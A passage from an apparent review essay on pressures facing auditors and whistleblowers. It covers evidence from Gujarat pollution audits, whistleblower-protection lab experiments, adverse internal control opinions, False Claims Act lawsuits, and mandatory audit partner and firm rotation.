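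But the candidates could not choose where to apply, so the game tests whom groups pick and not who wants the job, which was the question in the models of bureaucrats and threatened officials. Players could report only when somebody had lied, so voters had no reason to fear a false accusation. The lies also had no victims, whereas a hospital ward might welcome a colleague whose reports protect patients. The voters were the candidate's equals, and they and she could report on each other. A ministry that picks its own inspector has more to hide and needs nobody else's consent, so it might be even choosier, but the game did not test that.

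### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat picked their own inspectors. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change that for some factories.

Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could lose their certificate for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated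 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants and ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
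- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. They found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%. So about 29 in every 100 readings were false passes, compared with about 5 under the new system. On average, auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the new system cut this gap to about 0.09.

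Fear of losing a client cannot explain all the false readings. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-checks. Some of these plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, and an auditor who lied only to please a plant would have no reason to make it look dirtier than it was. Writing down a passing number was probably cheaper than running the test, and a plant that wanted only a pass at the lowest price had no reason to object.

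Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Across all firms the difference was 15 points. The new system therefore changed how existing auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones. It weakened the deterrence channel by taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

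The same-firm comparison has two weaknesses. First, it rests mainly on what the auditors reported. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings with the back-checks instead, they found an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Second, an audit firm can run several teams, so it might have sent its more careful people to the plants where it expected back-checks. Some of the change would then come from the choice of staff.

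About six months after the last audits, a survey of the plants found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for fewer than 10% of readings up to one and a half times the limit, but for more than 70% of readings over ten times the limit. A plant slightly above the limit therefore had little to fear even from an honest audit. The size of the average reduction is less certain, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

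### Which part of the package worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They added pay for accuracy a year later, which allows a rougher test of its effect. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling during the first year, probably because the plants were cleaning up. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. No other known change explains the jump, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonus, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

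Tentative evidence suggests that the back-checks may also have helped. After the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, firms that had recently had such a visit reported more accurately at other such plants, presumably because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Firms that worked under both systems had the extra income at all their plants, yet they reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the money or passed some of it back to the plant. Back-checks alone would also have been weak, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought in clients. The effect of random assignment is the hardest to isolate, because the Gujarat experiment never tested it separately. The student game helps a little, because its two conditions differed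 only in whether members could choose who joined. Removing that choice was enough to make lying unprofitable, though the participants were students and no fees were involved.

The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. Duflo and colleagues call these figures tentative. They also warn that two years may be too short for problems such as collusion between auditors and back-checkers to appear. In financial auditing, where it takes time to learn a client's books, they suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Longer assignments would also make sense in the proposals for assigning auditors to AI developers, if each new auditor needed months to understand a company's systems.

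### Protection and false reports

The Gujarat reform took away the plants' power over their auditors, whereas whistleblower laws usually leave employers with power over their employees and forbid certain uses of it. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested several versions of such a law on 600 students at the University of Hamburg.

In each of 30 rounds, an employer could break a rule to gain 50 points at a third person's expense. Her employee could then ask a prosecutor to investigate, even if she had not broken the rule. The prosecutor knew only whether the employee had reported her, and an investigation was worth its cost only if she was guilty. Unless the employee was protected, the employer could then dismiss him and hire a replacement who produced 70 points. Strong employees produced 80 points and weak ones 30, so the employer had a business reason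 to dismiss only the weak ones.

Without protection, employers dismissed nearly all weak employees, whatever they had done. They dismissed 30% of the strong employees who reported and 1% of those who kept quiet. An employer lost ten points for each of these reprisals and gained no obvious advantage later, because the computer drew new groups for every round.

The main comparison was between no protection, protection for anyone who files a report, and protection only if an investigation confirms the report:

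| | No protection | Any report protects | Only a confirmed report protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong employees who report a real violation | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Weak employees who report a real violation | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Strong employees who report an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak employees who report an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigate | 93% | 65% | 79% |
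| Employers with a strong employee who break the rule | 42% | 56% | 46% |
| Employers with a weak employee who break the rule | 38% | 39% | 20% |

When any report brought protection, employees reported more real violations, but most weak employees also accused innocent employers to save their jobs. Some strong employees did the same, although employers almost never dismissed them for keeping quiet. Those who always filed false reports were on average more risk-averse than those who never did.

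Prosecutors responded by investigating fewer reports, which cancelled the benefit. Without protection, the chance that a strong employee would report a real violation and that the prosecutor would then investigate was 0.64 × 0.93, or about 60%. With protection for any report it was 0.89 × 0.65, or 58%. For weak employees the chance fell from 71% to 63%. Employers therefore had no more to fear than before, and they broke the rule at least as often. (The rise from 42% to 56% is not statistically significant.)

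In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a beneficiary can help hide whether an overseer has reported by ignoring some accusations. This could not work in this game, because employers saw who had reported.

Protecting only whistleblowers whose reports were confirmed removed most of the false reports and kept most of the true ones. Mechtenberg and colleagues still don't recommend it as a policy, because real investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and can take years, during which the whistleblower has no protection. In a version of the game where investigators failed to detect 30% of violations, employers broke the rule more often. The delay would matter less for an inspector whose findings can be checked within days by a second team, like the engineering colleges in Gujarat.

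People made the false reports to protect themselves from being dismissed for other reasons. Auditors and inspectors have to file reports anyway, so filing one would be a poor basis for protection. But a rule that protected anyone who had recently made an adverse finding would give weak performers the same reason to invent one.

Measures other than protection can also get people to report. In the laboratory study *Whistleblowing* (2016, final version 2025), Schmolke and Utikal found that fines for staying silent, rewards for reporting, and a simple command to report each made reports more likely. The command's effect is encouraging for bodies whose staff have a duty to report but receive no bonus for doing so.

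A newer experiment looked at pressure from the market instead of from an employer. *The sound of silence*, a preregistered study presented in Cambridge in 2025, tested whether competition between firms discourages whistleblowing. Managers broke the law somewhat more under competition, but reporting did not fall significantly overall. It fell among participants in Birmingham but not in Cambridge. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the difference may be due to chance. It is still a reason for caution about the Hamburg percentages, which come from students at a single university.

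### Fear, entry and exit

Deterrence has the best experimental support of the three channels, since both students and professional audit firms reported differently when the consequences changed. The auditors in Gujarat also responded quickly, reporting higher pollution at the treated plants from the first season of the new system. This fits the immediate rebound in the turnover calculation.

The evidence on selective entry comes from one student game, in which players of equal standing voted on each other. The experiments cover only the first step of selective exit. Employers in the Hamburg game dismissed people for reporting, but those people returned in the next round, so the dismissals never changed who was available to report. In the student game, the computer chose at random who left. The Gujarat study did not track which audit firms gained or lost business over the years.

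The turnover formula can show how the entry and exit effects in the two laboratory games might combine. Suppose the overseen party removes 30% of those who make an adverse finding, as Hamburg employers did with strong employees, and the other values stay as before (a = 0.5, b = 0.1, e = 0.10). If half of all recruits are strict, the long-run strict share is 34%. If nobody loses a job for reporting but only a quarter of recruits are strict, as the votes in the student game would roughly imply, the share is 25%. With both dismissals and biased hiring, it is about 15%. On these numbers, biased hiring lowers the strict share more than dismissals do, but the order could easily reverse in a real office, where neither rate is known.

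## Career and hiring records of auditors and whistleblowers

Audit filings and American court papers go back years, and many name the people and companies involved. Researchers can therefore use them to study what a critical report does to the rest of a career, which they cannot do with laboratory games, because those end within hours. But the auditors and employees who reported problems were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways too.

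### What an adverse opinion tells investors

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after several large accounting scandals. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year. These are the routines that keep the accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve large payments. At all but the smaller listed companies, the outside auditor must also publish an opinion on the controls. The auditor must issue an *adverse internal control opinion* if it finds a *material weakness* that the company has not fixed by the end of the year. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will not be prevented or caught, though the accounts may still be correct.

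Auditors have some freedom in deciding whether a flaw in a company's internal controls is material. If they classify it as a "significant deficiency" instead, they need to tell only the company's managers and the board's audit committee. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) point out in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* that auditors can legitimately disagree about the right label. An auditor who wants to please a client can therefore often choose the milder label without writing anything plainly false.

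Adverse opinions are useful for studying retaliation because they make the company look bad but not the auditor. An auditor who reports a material weakness has done what the law requires, while the company may face a falling share price and more expensive loans. When a company has to correct accounts it has already published, its auditor also looks bad for having missed the error, so a client that then leaves may be rejecting poor work rather than retaliating.

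Auditors issued these opinions in 16.2% of their reports on controls in 2005 and in 4.6% in 2020, CFO Dive reported. Controls have improved since the act took effect, but later corrections to accounts suggest that auditors and managers also left many weaknesses unreported. Newton and colleagues cite a finding that only 22% of corrections to annual accounts between 2005 and 2012 came after a report of a material weakness. Some of the other 78% probably involved errors that got past sound controls, rather than weaknesses that went unreported.

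### Audit offices that lose business

In *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, Cowle and Rowe (2022) examined whether an audit office (one firm's branch in one city) loses business from companies it has not criticised. Earlier research had found that companies often change auditors after an adverse opinion, so Cowle and Rowe left those departures out of their measure of growth. For example, if an office with 20 clients gives one an adverse opinion and loses it, growth is measured from the other 19. If 18 of those remain a year later and no new clients join, the measure records a decline of one client in 19, or about 5%.

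Offices that issued adverse opinions had about 2.8% lower client growth and collected about 4.2% less in fees, according to Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*, which summarises the published article. In a draft that Cowle and Rowe (2019) presented three years earlier, offices that issued at least one adverse opinion had about 8% lower fee growth in the following year, roughly twice the published estimate for fees, and 2.5% lower client growth. The draft used data from 2004 to 2016, covering 885 offices of 358 audit firms by the count in Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*.

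The average office in the draft had 13 clients, so a difference of 2.8% is roughly one client for every three years in which an office issues an adverse opinion. Accounting Today describes a much larger difference between two San Francisco offices of large firms. One audited 12 public companies, criticised none of them and had 14 the next year. The other audited 26, criticised one and fell to 21. That drop of nearly 20% is many times the average effect, so most of it probably had other causes.

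Audit offices that issue adverse opinions lose growth mainly because fewer new clients hire them, and less because existing clients leave. The loss is larger when the criticised company is well known locally, or when the weakness affects the whole company rather than one part of its accounts. Rowe told Accounting Today that "word gets around". In the draft paper, the effect faded after two years. The published article adds that offices regain some of the lost growth when they issue fewer adverse opinions.

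Under the act, a committee of board members formally chooses the auditor, rather than managers, but the results suggest that this does not fully protect strict auditors. Cowle told her university that committees vary in how well they resist management, and other research suggests that those with more financial experts do it better.

A small yearly penalty could matter if it recurred. An office that grew 2.8% more slowly than its rivals every year would be about a quarter smaller than them after ten years. Strict offices would then be doing less of the city's auditing, even though nobody had dismissed a strict auditor. This assumes that the penalty stays the same size however often an office incurs it, which Cowle and Rowe did not establish.

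### Were these offices worse or more expensive?

In their draft, Cowle and Rowe still find a loss of growth at offices that issue more adverse opinions after adjusting for other reasons companies might avoid those offices, such as poor work or high prices. They adjust for errors in the clients' accounts, pending lawsuits against the firm, expertise in the client's industry and changes in fees beyond what the clients' characteristics would predict. They also adjust for weaknesses that managers at smaller companies had reported themselves, in case the office simply had troubled clients.

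A further test compares each office with itself in other years, so lasting differences between offices, such as one always being careless or expensive, can't explain the result. The recovery after two years also fits a reputation for strictness better than permanently poor work.

Cowle and Rowe probably underestimate the gap in growth between offices that issued adverse opinions and those that didn't. When they calculate an office's growth, they leave out the loss of any client it criticised, but they count every departure from an office that criticised nobody. This makes growth at offices that issued adverse opinions look slightly better than it was.

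The tests are less able to rule out the effects of temporary changes. A new head of office might introduce stricter audit testing and also annoy clients in other ways, which would reduce growth for a year or two. Thorough audits also take up more of the client's staff time, which the audit fee doesn't include, so companies may be avoiding the extra work as much as the bad publicity. The strict office loses business in either case, but a company that mainly feared extra work might accept a strict auditor who was quick.

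The draft reports that companies leaving a critical office after a clean opinion tended to move to an office that issued fewer adverse opinions. The critical offices were left with clients who were less likely to misstate their accounts. The riskiest companies therefore seem to end up with the most lenient auditors, which matters more for oversight than the loss of fees.

This sorting can reduce findings even if no auditor changes. Suppose that a strict office and a lenient one each audit 50 companies with a material weakness. The strict office reports 80% of the weaknesses and the lenient one 20%, for a total of 40 + 10 = 50. Then 20 of the strict office's clients with weaknesses move to the lenient office, and 20 sound companies move the other way. The total falls to 30 × 0.8 + 70 × 0.2 = 38, although both offices have the same number of clients, the same staff and the same standards as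 before. The turnover formula leaves out this loss because it assumes that strict and compliant overseers check equally troubled parties.

### Partners who sign the opinion

An audit firm that wants to keep its clients can penalize the engagement partner, the senior member of the firm who leads an audit, for issuing an adverse opinion. Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, followed partners' assignments from year to year. Firms were more likely to take a partner off a client if she had issued an adverse opinion to any of her clients in the previous year. Her later clients paid lower fees and were less prestigious, and these effects lasted at least three years.

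The available figures come from a March 2023 draft described in Ho's *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners*. The draft used opinions filed from 2017 to 2020 and tracked changes through 2021. About 6.7% of the observations involved a partner who had issued an adverse opinion. Clients of these partners were about 4.4% more likely than others to get a new partner within a year. Total fees from the partners' public clients grew 14.7% less, a difference of about $481,000 on an average portfolio of $3.27 million. The fees go to the firm, but Cowle told Accounting Today, in *Firms remove partners who fault clients' internal controls*, that other research links partners' pay to portfolio size.

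The partners also moved towards companies that don't need an auditor's opinion on controls. They gained about 10% more clients of this kind, but the new clients' fees offset less than a third of the fees they lost among companies that do need the opinion. A partner whom the firm moves in this way keeps her job and may audit as carefully as before, but she has fewer clients to whom she could give an adverse opinion on controls.

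Reassignment alone would change the mix of partners only slightly. If the 4.4% is a difference in percentage points, it can stand in for *r*, the chance of removal after a finding, in the turnover formula. With the other values from the earlier example and an even mix of recruits, the long-run share of strict overseers falls from 50% to 46%. This probably overstates the drop, because a partner who loses one client usually keeps others of the same kind. If adverse opinions have become rarer because of these career penalties, the fear of lower fees has probably contributed more than the departure of strict partners.

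Low-quality work is a possible explanation here too, as is the strain of dealing with a troubled company. The best evidence against both comes from partners who replaced the one who first issued an adverse opinion, saw that the weakness remained, and issued another. Bakke and colleagues found that the first partner was penalized but these successors were not, although they had also signed an adverse opinion about the same kind of company. If firms were reacting to the client's difficulties, or to adverse opinions in general, the successors should have been penalized as well.

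Some doubts remain about this comparison. A firm may blame the first partner for not noticing the weakness in earlier years, when the client could still have fixed it quietly. It may also send its most trusted partners to take over difficult clients, and their standing would protect them. Successors who issue repeat opinions must also be a small part of an already small group, so there may be too few of them to detect a modest penalty.

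Other patterns suggest that firms act to keep clients happy. The consequences are worse when the criticised company is important to the local office, and at firms outside the four largest, which can less easily afford to lose a client. The results hold when Bakke and colleagues allow for the rule that partners must leave a client after a fixed number of years, and for cases where the client left the firm.

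According to the 2023 draft, the consequences are also greater when the opinion depended more on the partner's judgement. Firms may be punishing partners who could have gone along with the client and chose not to. But a disputed judgement is also more likely to be wrong, and a firm may sincerely believe that its partner was too harsh. A second auditor's independent view of the same controls would help distinguish these explanations, but neither the firm nor the client has much reason to pay for one.

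Auditors also face pressure from regulators, because those who do badly in inspections can lose pay and promotion, as *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* notes. In January 2026, Bakke and Rowe recommended in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* that regulators and boards also monitor how firms reassign partners after adverse opinions. This would take fairly little effort, since their study shows that assignment records can reveal such reassignments.

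### Shopping for a better opinion

A company that expects an adverse opinion can look for a more lenient auditor before the current one delivers it. Accountants call this *opinion shopping*. It is hard to detect because a company can also avoid criticism by keeping an auditor who is already lenient.

For each company in each year, Newton and colleagues estimated the chance of an adverse opinion if the company kept its auditor and the chance if it dismissed the auditor. A company that cares only about the opinion will switch if the first is 12% and the second 7%, but stay if they are 4% and 9%. The difference should not affect the decisions of companies that don't shop for opinions.

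The study used about 11,400 yearly observations from 2005 to 2011 of companies that one of the four largest firms had audited the year before. Companies made the choices predicted to benefit them, and would have received more adverse opinions if they had made the opposite ones. The pattern was strongest in cities where rival audit firms competed closely. It was weaker when a company moved from one of the four largest firms to another, so smaller firms may have been more lenient.

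The timing of dismissals supports this reading. Auditors usually settle on their opinion late in the year, when a company can best predict it. Opinion shopping was more evident among the 85 companies that dismissed their auditor in the second half of the year than among the 237 that did so earlier. More than half of the late group moved to a mid-sized or small firm, compared with a third of the early group.

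Some of these companies may have been improving. A company that repairs its controls and hires a new auditor in the same year will get a better opinion even if the new auditor is not lenient. Newton and colleagues adjust for a recent change of chief executive or finance chief, but they cannot observe repairs directly. Earlier work they cite found that companies with adverse opinions often moved to higher-quality auditors, as a company trying to reform would. Probably some companies were reforming and others were shopping for a lenient auditor. Newton and colleagues also found signs of shopping among companies whose accounts later proved wrong although nobody had reported a weakness at the time, and repairs do not explain those cases well.

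Opinion shopping doesn't explain most of the decline in adverse opinions during those years, because the pattern was about as strong from 2008 to 2011 as from 2005 to 2007. Shopping may, however, have kept the number of adverse opinions too low throughout the period.

Together, the studies of offices, partners and companies describe how auditors come under pressure without any single company having to threaten them. Companies prefer lenient auditors, offices with a strict reputation attract fewer clients, and audit firms move the partners who criticised a client. The Gujarat reform stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, but American companies still choose and pay theirs.

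### Employees who sue for the government

An employee who reports wrongdoing can lose her whole income, not just one client. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied what happened to employees who sued under the False Claims Act. This law requires anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. More than half of the lawsuits in the study concerned the Department of Health and Human Services, which pays for much of American health care.

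The False Claims Act lets a private person who knows of fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The court keeps the lawsuit secret, typically for about two years, while the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to join the case. During that time the accused company may not know that anyone has sued. But many employees who sue have already complained to a manager, so the company can often guess who sued.

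Dey and colleagues obtained court documents for 1,926 of 5,138 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, and examined 897 employees who had raised the problem inside the company before suing. By these employees' own accounts, their companies ignored the problem in 60% of cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. The employees also reported that the companies fired 37% of them, harassed 16%, threatened 10% and demoted 6%. Another 7% resigned, and only about a fifth reported no retaliation.

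To follow the whistleblowers' later careers, Dey and colleagues searched a professional networking site and found profiles for 89 of them, all from publicly listed companies. These whistleblowers started a new job an average of 1.1 years after leaving the accused company. The table compares their old job with that new job and with the latest job on their profile, which began about eight years after the lawsuit.

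| Compared with the job at the accused company | Next job | Latest job |
|---|---|---|
| Equal or better | 52% | 58% |
| Worse | 10% | 12% |
| Self-employed | 21% | 16% |
| Too little information | 16% | 15% |
| In a different industry | 35% | 42% |
| In a different state | 16% | 24% |

These careers went better than the usual picture of ruined whistleblowers suggests. But the rise from 52% to 58% is weak evidence that prospects improve over time, because in a group of 89 it is a difference of about five people. Some people also change industry or state without having reported anyone.

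The whistleblowers suffered a lasting loss of income. Dey and colleagues matched 86 of them with coworkers of similar age and position. Over periods of one, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers lived in neighbourhoods where the typical income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower than the comparison would predict, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The measure is rough because it registers a loss of income only if the person moves house or the neighbourhood changes.

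The average expected reward, about $140,000, is more than twenty times the yearly loss. But fewer than 30% of the lawsuits in the study ended in a settlement, so many whistleblowers took the loss and received no reward. Those who received money waited about four years on average.

Senior staff may fare differently, though there is little evidence. Of the six senior managers with profiles, none moved straight to an equal or better job, and three became self-employed. Ordinary employees had the longest gap between jobs, at 1.4 years. The full study finds income losses among both ordinary employees and middle managers, but the researchers' summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, describes substantial costs only for ordinary employees.

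Whistleblowers were no more likely than their matched colleagues to divorce, commit traffic offences or acquire a legal record. But these public records do not cover mental health. Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed research that includes reports of anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts after whistleblowing, so whistleblowers with clean public records may still have suffered serious harm.

Whistleblowers' later career success can also be a misleading measure of oversight. If a hospital fires a nurse for reporting false bills and she finds a better job in another industry, her career has recovered, but the hospital has still lost the person who reported the bills. About 45% of the employees who had complained internally soon resigned or were fired. Dey and colleagues did not examine who replaced them.

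### How common retaliation is

The 37% firing rate is for people who sued, and many of them may have sued because they were fired. In a study of fraud cases against drug companies, cited by Dey and colleagues, nearly all insiders first tried to solve the problem internally. Few had intended to go to court, but they eventually did so because of how the company responded.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 employees report a problem internally and their companies fire 50 of them. Half of the fired employees sue, but only one in twenty of the others does, so there are 25 lawsuits from fired employees and about 48 from the rest. Someone who read only the court papers would conclude that companies had fired about a third of the whistleblowers, when the true rate was 5%.

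The study also relied on whistleblowers' own accounts in court papers, which were written to win a case, and did not check the companies' versions. A manager may have had other grounds for firing somebody, as the agency argued successfully in the Mouton-Miller case. Around 2,500 lawsuits from the period were still sealed when the original author compiled the list that the researchers used. In some of them, the whistleblower had persuaded the judge to keep the case sealed because she still worked for the company. These whistleblowers may have suffered less than those in the study because their employers did not know about the lawsuits.

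Older tallies have even narrower sources. One study that Dey and colleagues cite covered 17 employees who had exposed corporate frauds, and 82% of them were fired, resigned under pressure or were given significantly different duties. Two American advocacy groups that reviewed complaints from whistleblowers found that over half reported being fired and over 90% reported reprisals or threats. Whistleblowers whose employers treated them well seldom contact advocacy groups, so these complaints probably overrepresent those who faced retaliation.

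Networking profiles probably exaggerate how well people recover, because people with good new jobs have a reason to keep a public profile and those who have given up looking for work do not. The 89 profiles came from more than 1,600 employees the researchers had identified. The lawsuits may have the opposite bias and exaggerate how often companies retaliate.

Surveys of a whole workforce avoid part of this problem, because they also reach people who reported something and never went to court. Their results still depend on what employees regard as retaliation. Employees who have already left the organisation usually don't receive the questionnaire, so a survey can miss the people whom retaliation harmed most.

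In surveys of US federal employees in the 1980s and early 1990s, the share of whistleblowers who said they had suffered retaliation rose even as Congress was strengthening their legal protection. Managers may have become more hostile, or employees may have learned to recognise and name reprisals they had previously put up with. The law may also have encouraged people to report in more dangerous situations.

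A stronger law could raise the rate of retaliation among whistleblowers, even while making each of them safer, if it led employees at higher risk to report. Suppose 100 employees report under a weak law and 20 of them suffer retaliation. Another 100 stay silent because half of them would suffer it if they reported. A stronger law then reduces everyone's risk by a quarter, and the silent group decides to report. Retaliation now affects 15 people in the first group and about 38 in the second, so the number of reports has doubled but the rate of retaliation has risen from 20% to 26%. A rising rate is therefore poor evidence that a law has failed, unless the same survey also shows who was reporting and about what.

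The lawsuits do not include wrongdoing that nobody reported. Of the employees who sued without first telling their company, 9.4% said they had not told it because they feared retaliation, though nearly 90% gave no reason. Employees who were too afraid to come forward at all do not appear in court records, so the most intimidating employers could have the cleanest records, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model.

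### The colleagues who stay

Like most research on whistleblowers, these studies track the person who suffered for reporting. Even the work on audit partners, which records the fees a partner lost, does not measure how the remaining overseers behaved afterwards. Cowle told Accounting Today that harm to partners' careers "could certainly affect their likelihood to issue such opinions", and the 2023 draft suggested that critical auditors might leave the profession, but these effects, though plausible, cannot be established from one partner's lost fees.

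The same assignment data could help test whether moving a partner deters others. Researchers could compare offices where the firm moved a partner after an adverse opinion with offices where it kept her. If the other partners in the first group then issued fewer adverse opinions to similar companies, and those companies later had to correct their accounts just as often, deterrence would be the likely reason. Tracking the partners who joined each office would show whether the firm had also replaced strict partners with more lenient ones.

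Whistleblowers' colleagues are harder to study, because most have no duty to publish an opinion and there is no record of their silence. Researchers would need to ask the same employees, before and after a colleague's dismissal, what wrongdoing they had seen and whether they had reported it. They would also need to question people hired later.

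## Laws and rules that changed the cost of reporting or retaliating

Audit partners who issue adverse opinions may differ from their colleagues in ways that assignment records don't show, so those records cannot prove that the opinions caused what happened to the partners afterwards. A change in the law avoids part of this problem because, from a certain date, it changes the consequences of reporting for everyone it covers, whatever their character. If these people then report more and similar people elsewhere do not, the law is probably the reason.

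Suppose workers in each of two neighbouring states file 100 complaints a year. One state raises the penalties for reprisals, and complaints rise to 130 there and to 110 next door. Changes common to both states presumably account for 10 of the 30 extra complaints, which leaves 20 to attribute to the law. Economists call this a *difference-in-differences* comparison. It assumes that complaints would have risen by the same amount in both states without the law. If a factory fire prompted the law, the fire may also have prompted the 20 complaints. The comparison would also be unreliable if a second law took effect in the same month, or if employers anticipated the law and changed their behaviour early.

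The total still doesn't show whether the same people reported more or new people took their jobs. Researchers have to follow individuals to learn that.

### What rotation changes

Companies that expect an adverse opinion sometimes dismiss their auditor. Researchers who compare audits before and after a dismissal therefore cannot separate the effect of the new auditor from the company's reasons for wanting one. Mandatory rotation provides better evidence because the law sets the date years ahead, so the auditor's latest findings cannot have caused the change.

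Some rotation rules require only the partner who leads the audit to hand over to a colleague, so the firm keeps the client, while others require the whole firm to hand over to a competitor.

An auditor that cannot be reappointed gains little by pleasing the client and knows that another firm will soon review its work. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2013) quotes a remark about Enron, the energy company whose collapse also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The speaker argued that the two companies would have had a very different relationship if Andersen had known in 1996 that a rival would take over in 1997. However, the new auditor doesn't know the client's systems or history, and the departing one may put less effort into a client it is about to lose.

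Partner rotation weakens these incentives less than firm rotation does. The partner no longer has a personal stake in keeping the client, but her firm still does, and her successor is a colleague who may not want to embarrass her. Firm rotation also removes the firm's stake, but the new firm starts without the old team's knowledge of the client.

Neither kind of rotation lets the beneficiary choose the next auditor. The audit firm picks the new partner, and the company picks the new firm and might pick a lenient one. In Gujarat, a three-year limit on each auditor's stay at a plant did not prevent false readings.

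### Partner rotation in China and the United States

A regulation of October 2003 requires the partners who sign a Chinese listed company's audit to hand over to other partners after five years, or sooner if the company has only recently listed. From 2006, audit firms also had to give the Ministry of Finance an unusual piece of data, the profit each listed company had reported before the audit. If the published profit differs from that figure, the auditor found an error and got the company to correct it.

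Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) used these corrections to study 6,341 yearly audits from 2006 to 2010. CUHK Business School's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* reports that lead partners were more likely to require a correction in their last year before a mandatory handover. Their successors were also more likely to require one in their first year.

The two findings support different parts of the argument for rotation. A partner in her final year has known the client for years, so a fresh perspective can't explain her strictness. She probably expects her successor to find anything she lets through, which could damage her reputation within the firm. The successor's corrections do suggest that a fresh perspective helps, enough to outweigh her inexperience with the client. But the number of corrections also depends on how many errors the company makes.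 If managers test a new partner with bolder figures, she may correct more errors without being stricter than her predecessor.

Audit partner rotation works less well if partners can later return to the client. According to *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation*, Chinese partners may return to a former client after a cooling-off period, and those who do tend to treat that client more favourably. A partner who hopes to return still has a reason to keep the client happy. Another article from CUHK Business School describes the concern that outgoing and incoming auditors are often closely connected, which would make the successor a weaker check.

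*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, reports different results for the United States. On average, audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed, and there was little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. The paper uses confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the sample covers 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014.

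American audit firms also worked hard to make handovers smooth. Some had the next partner shadow the current one before taking over. Audit hours rose after the change, while fees fell. An earlier draft, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found that unscheduled partner changes and switches to another firm caused more disruption than planned handovers. Shadowing may prevent mistakes, but a successor who has spent months learning the job from her predecessor is also less likely to see it differently.

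The American and Chinese findings may differ because American partners already face inspections and expensive lawsuits, so the prospect of a successor's scrutiny may add little. A comparison within China fits this explanation. In *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) followed 273 listed companies and found better audits in the three years after a mandatory handover. The gains were largest in provinces with less developed legal systems and many competing audit firms, and absent where legal conventions were more developed. But the American and Chinese studies also measured quality in different ways, which could explain part of the gap.

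### Firm rotation in Italy

In 1975 Italy passed a rule requiring companies to rotate audit firms, and it applied the rule to all listed companies from the mid-1980s. In the period that researchers have studied most, a company appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, so it had to change firms after nine years. An audit firm could therefore hope for reappointment only during its first two terms.

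Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta compared the three terms in 1,184 yearly accounts of 171 companies from 1985 to 2004. They looked for signs of inflated profit in working capital, which here means mainly stock and unpaid customer bills, minus what the company owes its own suppliers. They assumed that working capital should grow in line with sales:

abnormal working capital = this year's working capital − (last year's working capital ÷ last year's sales) × this year's sales

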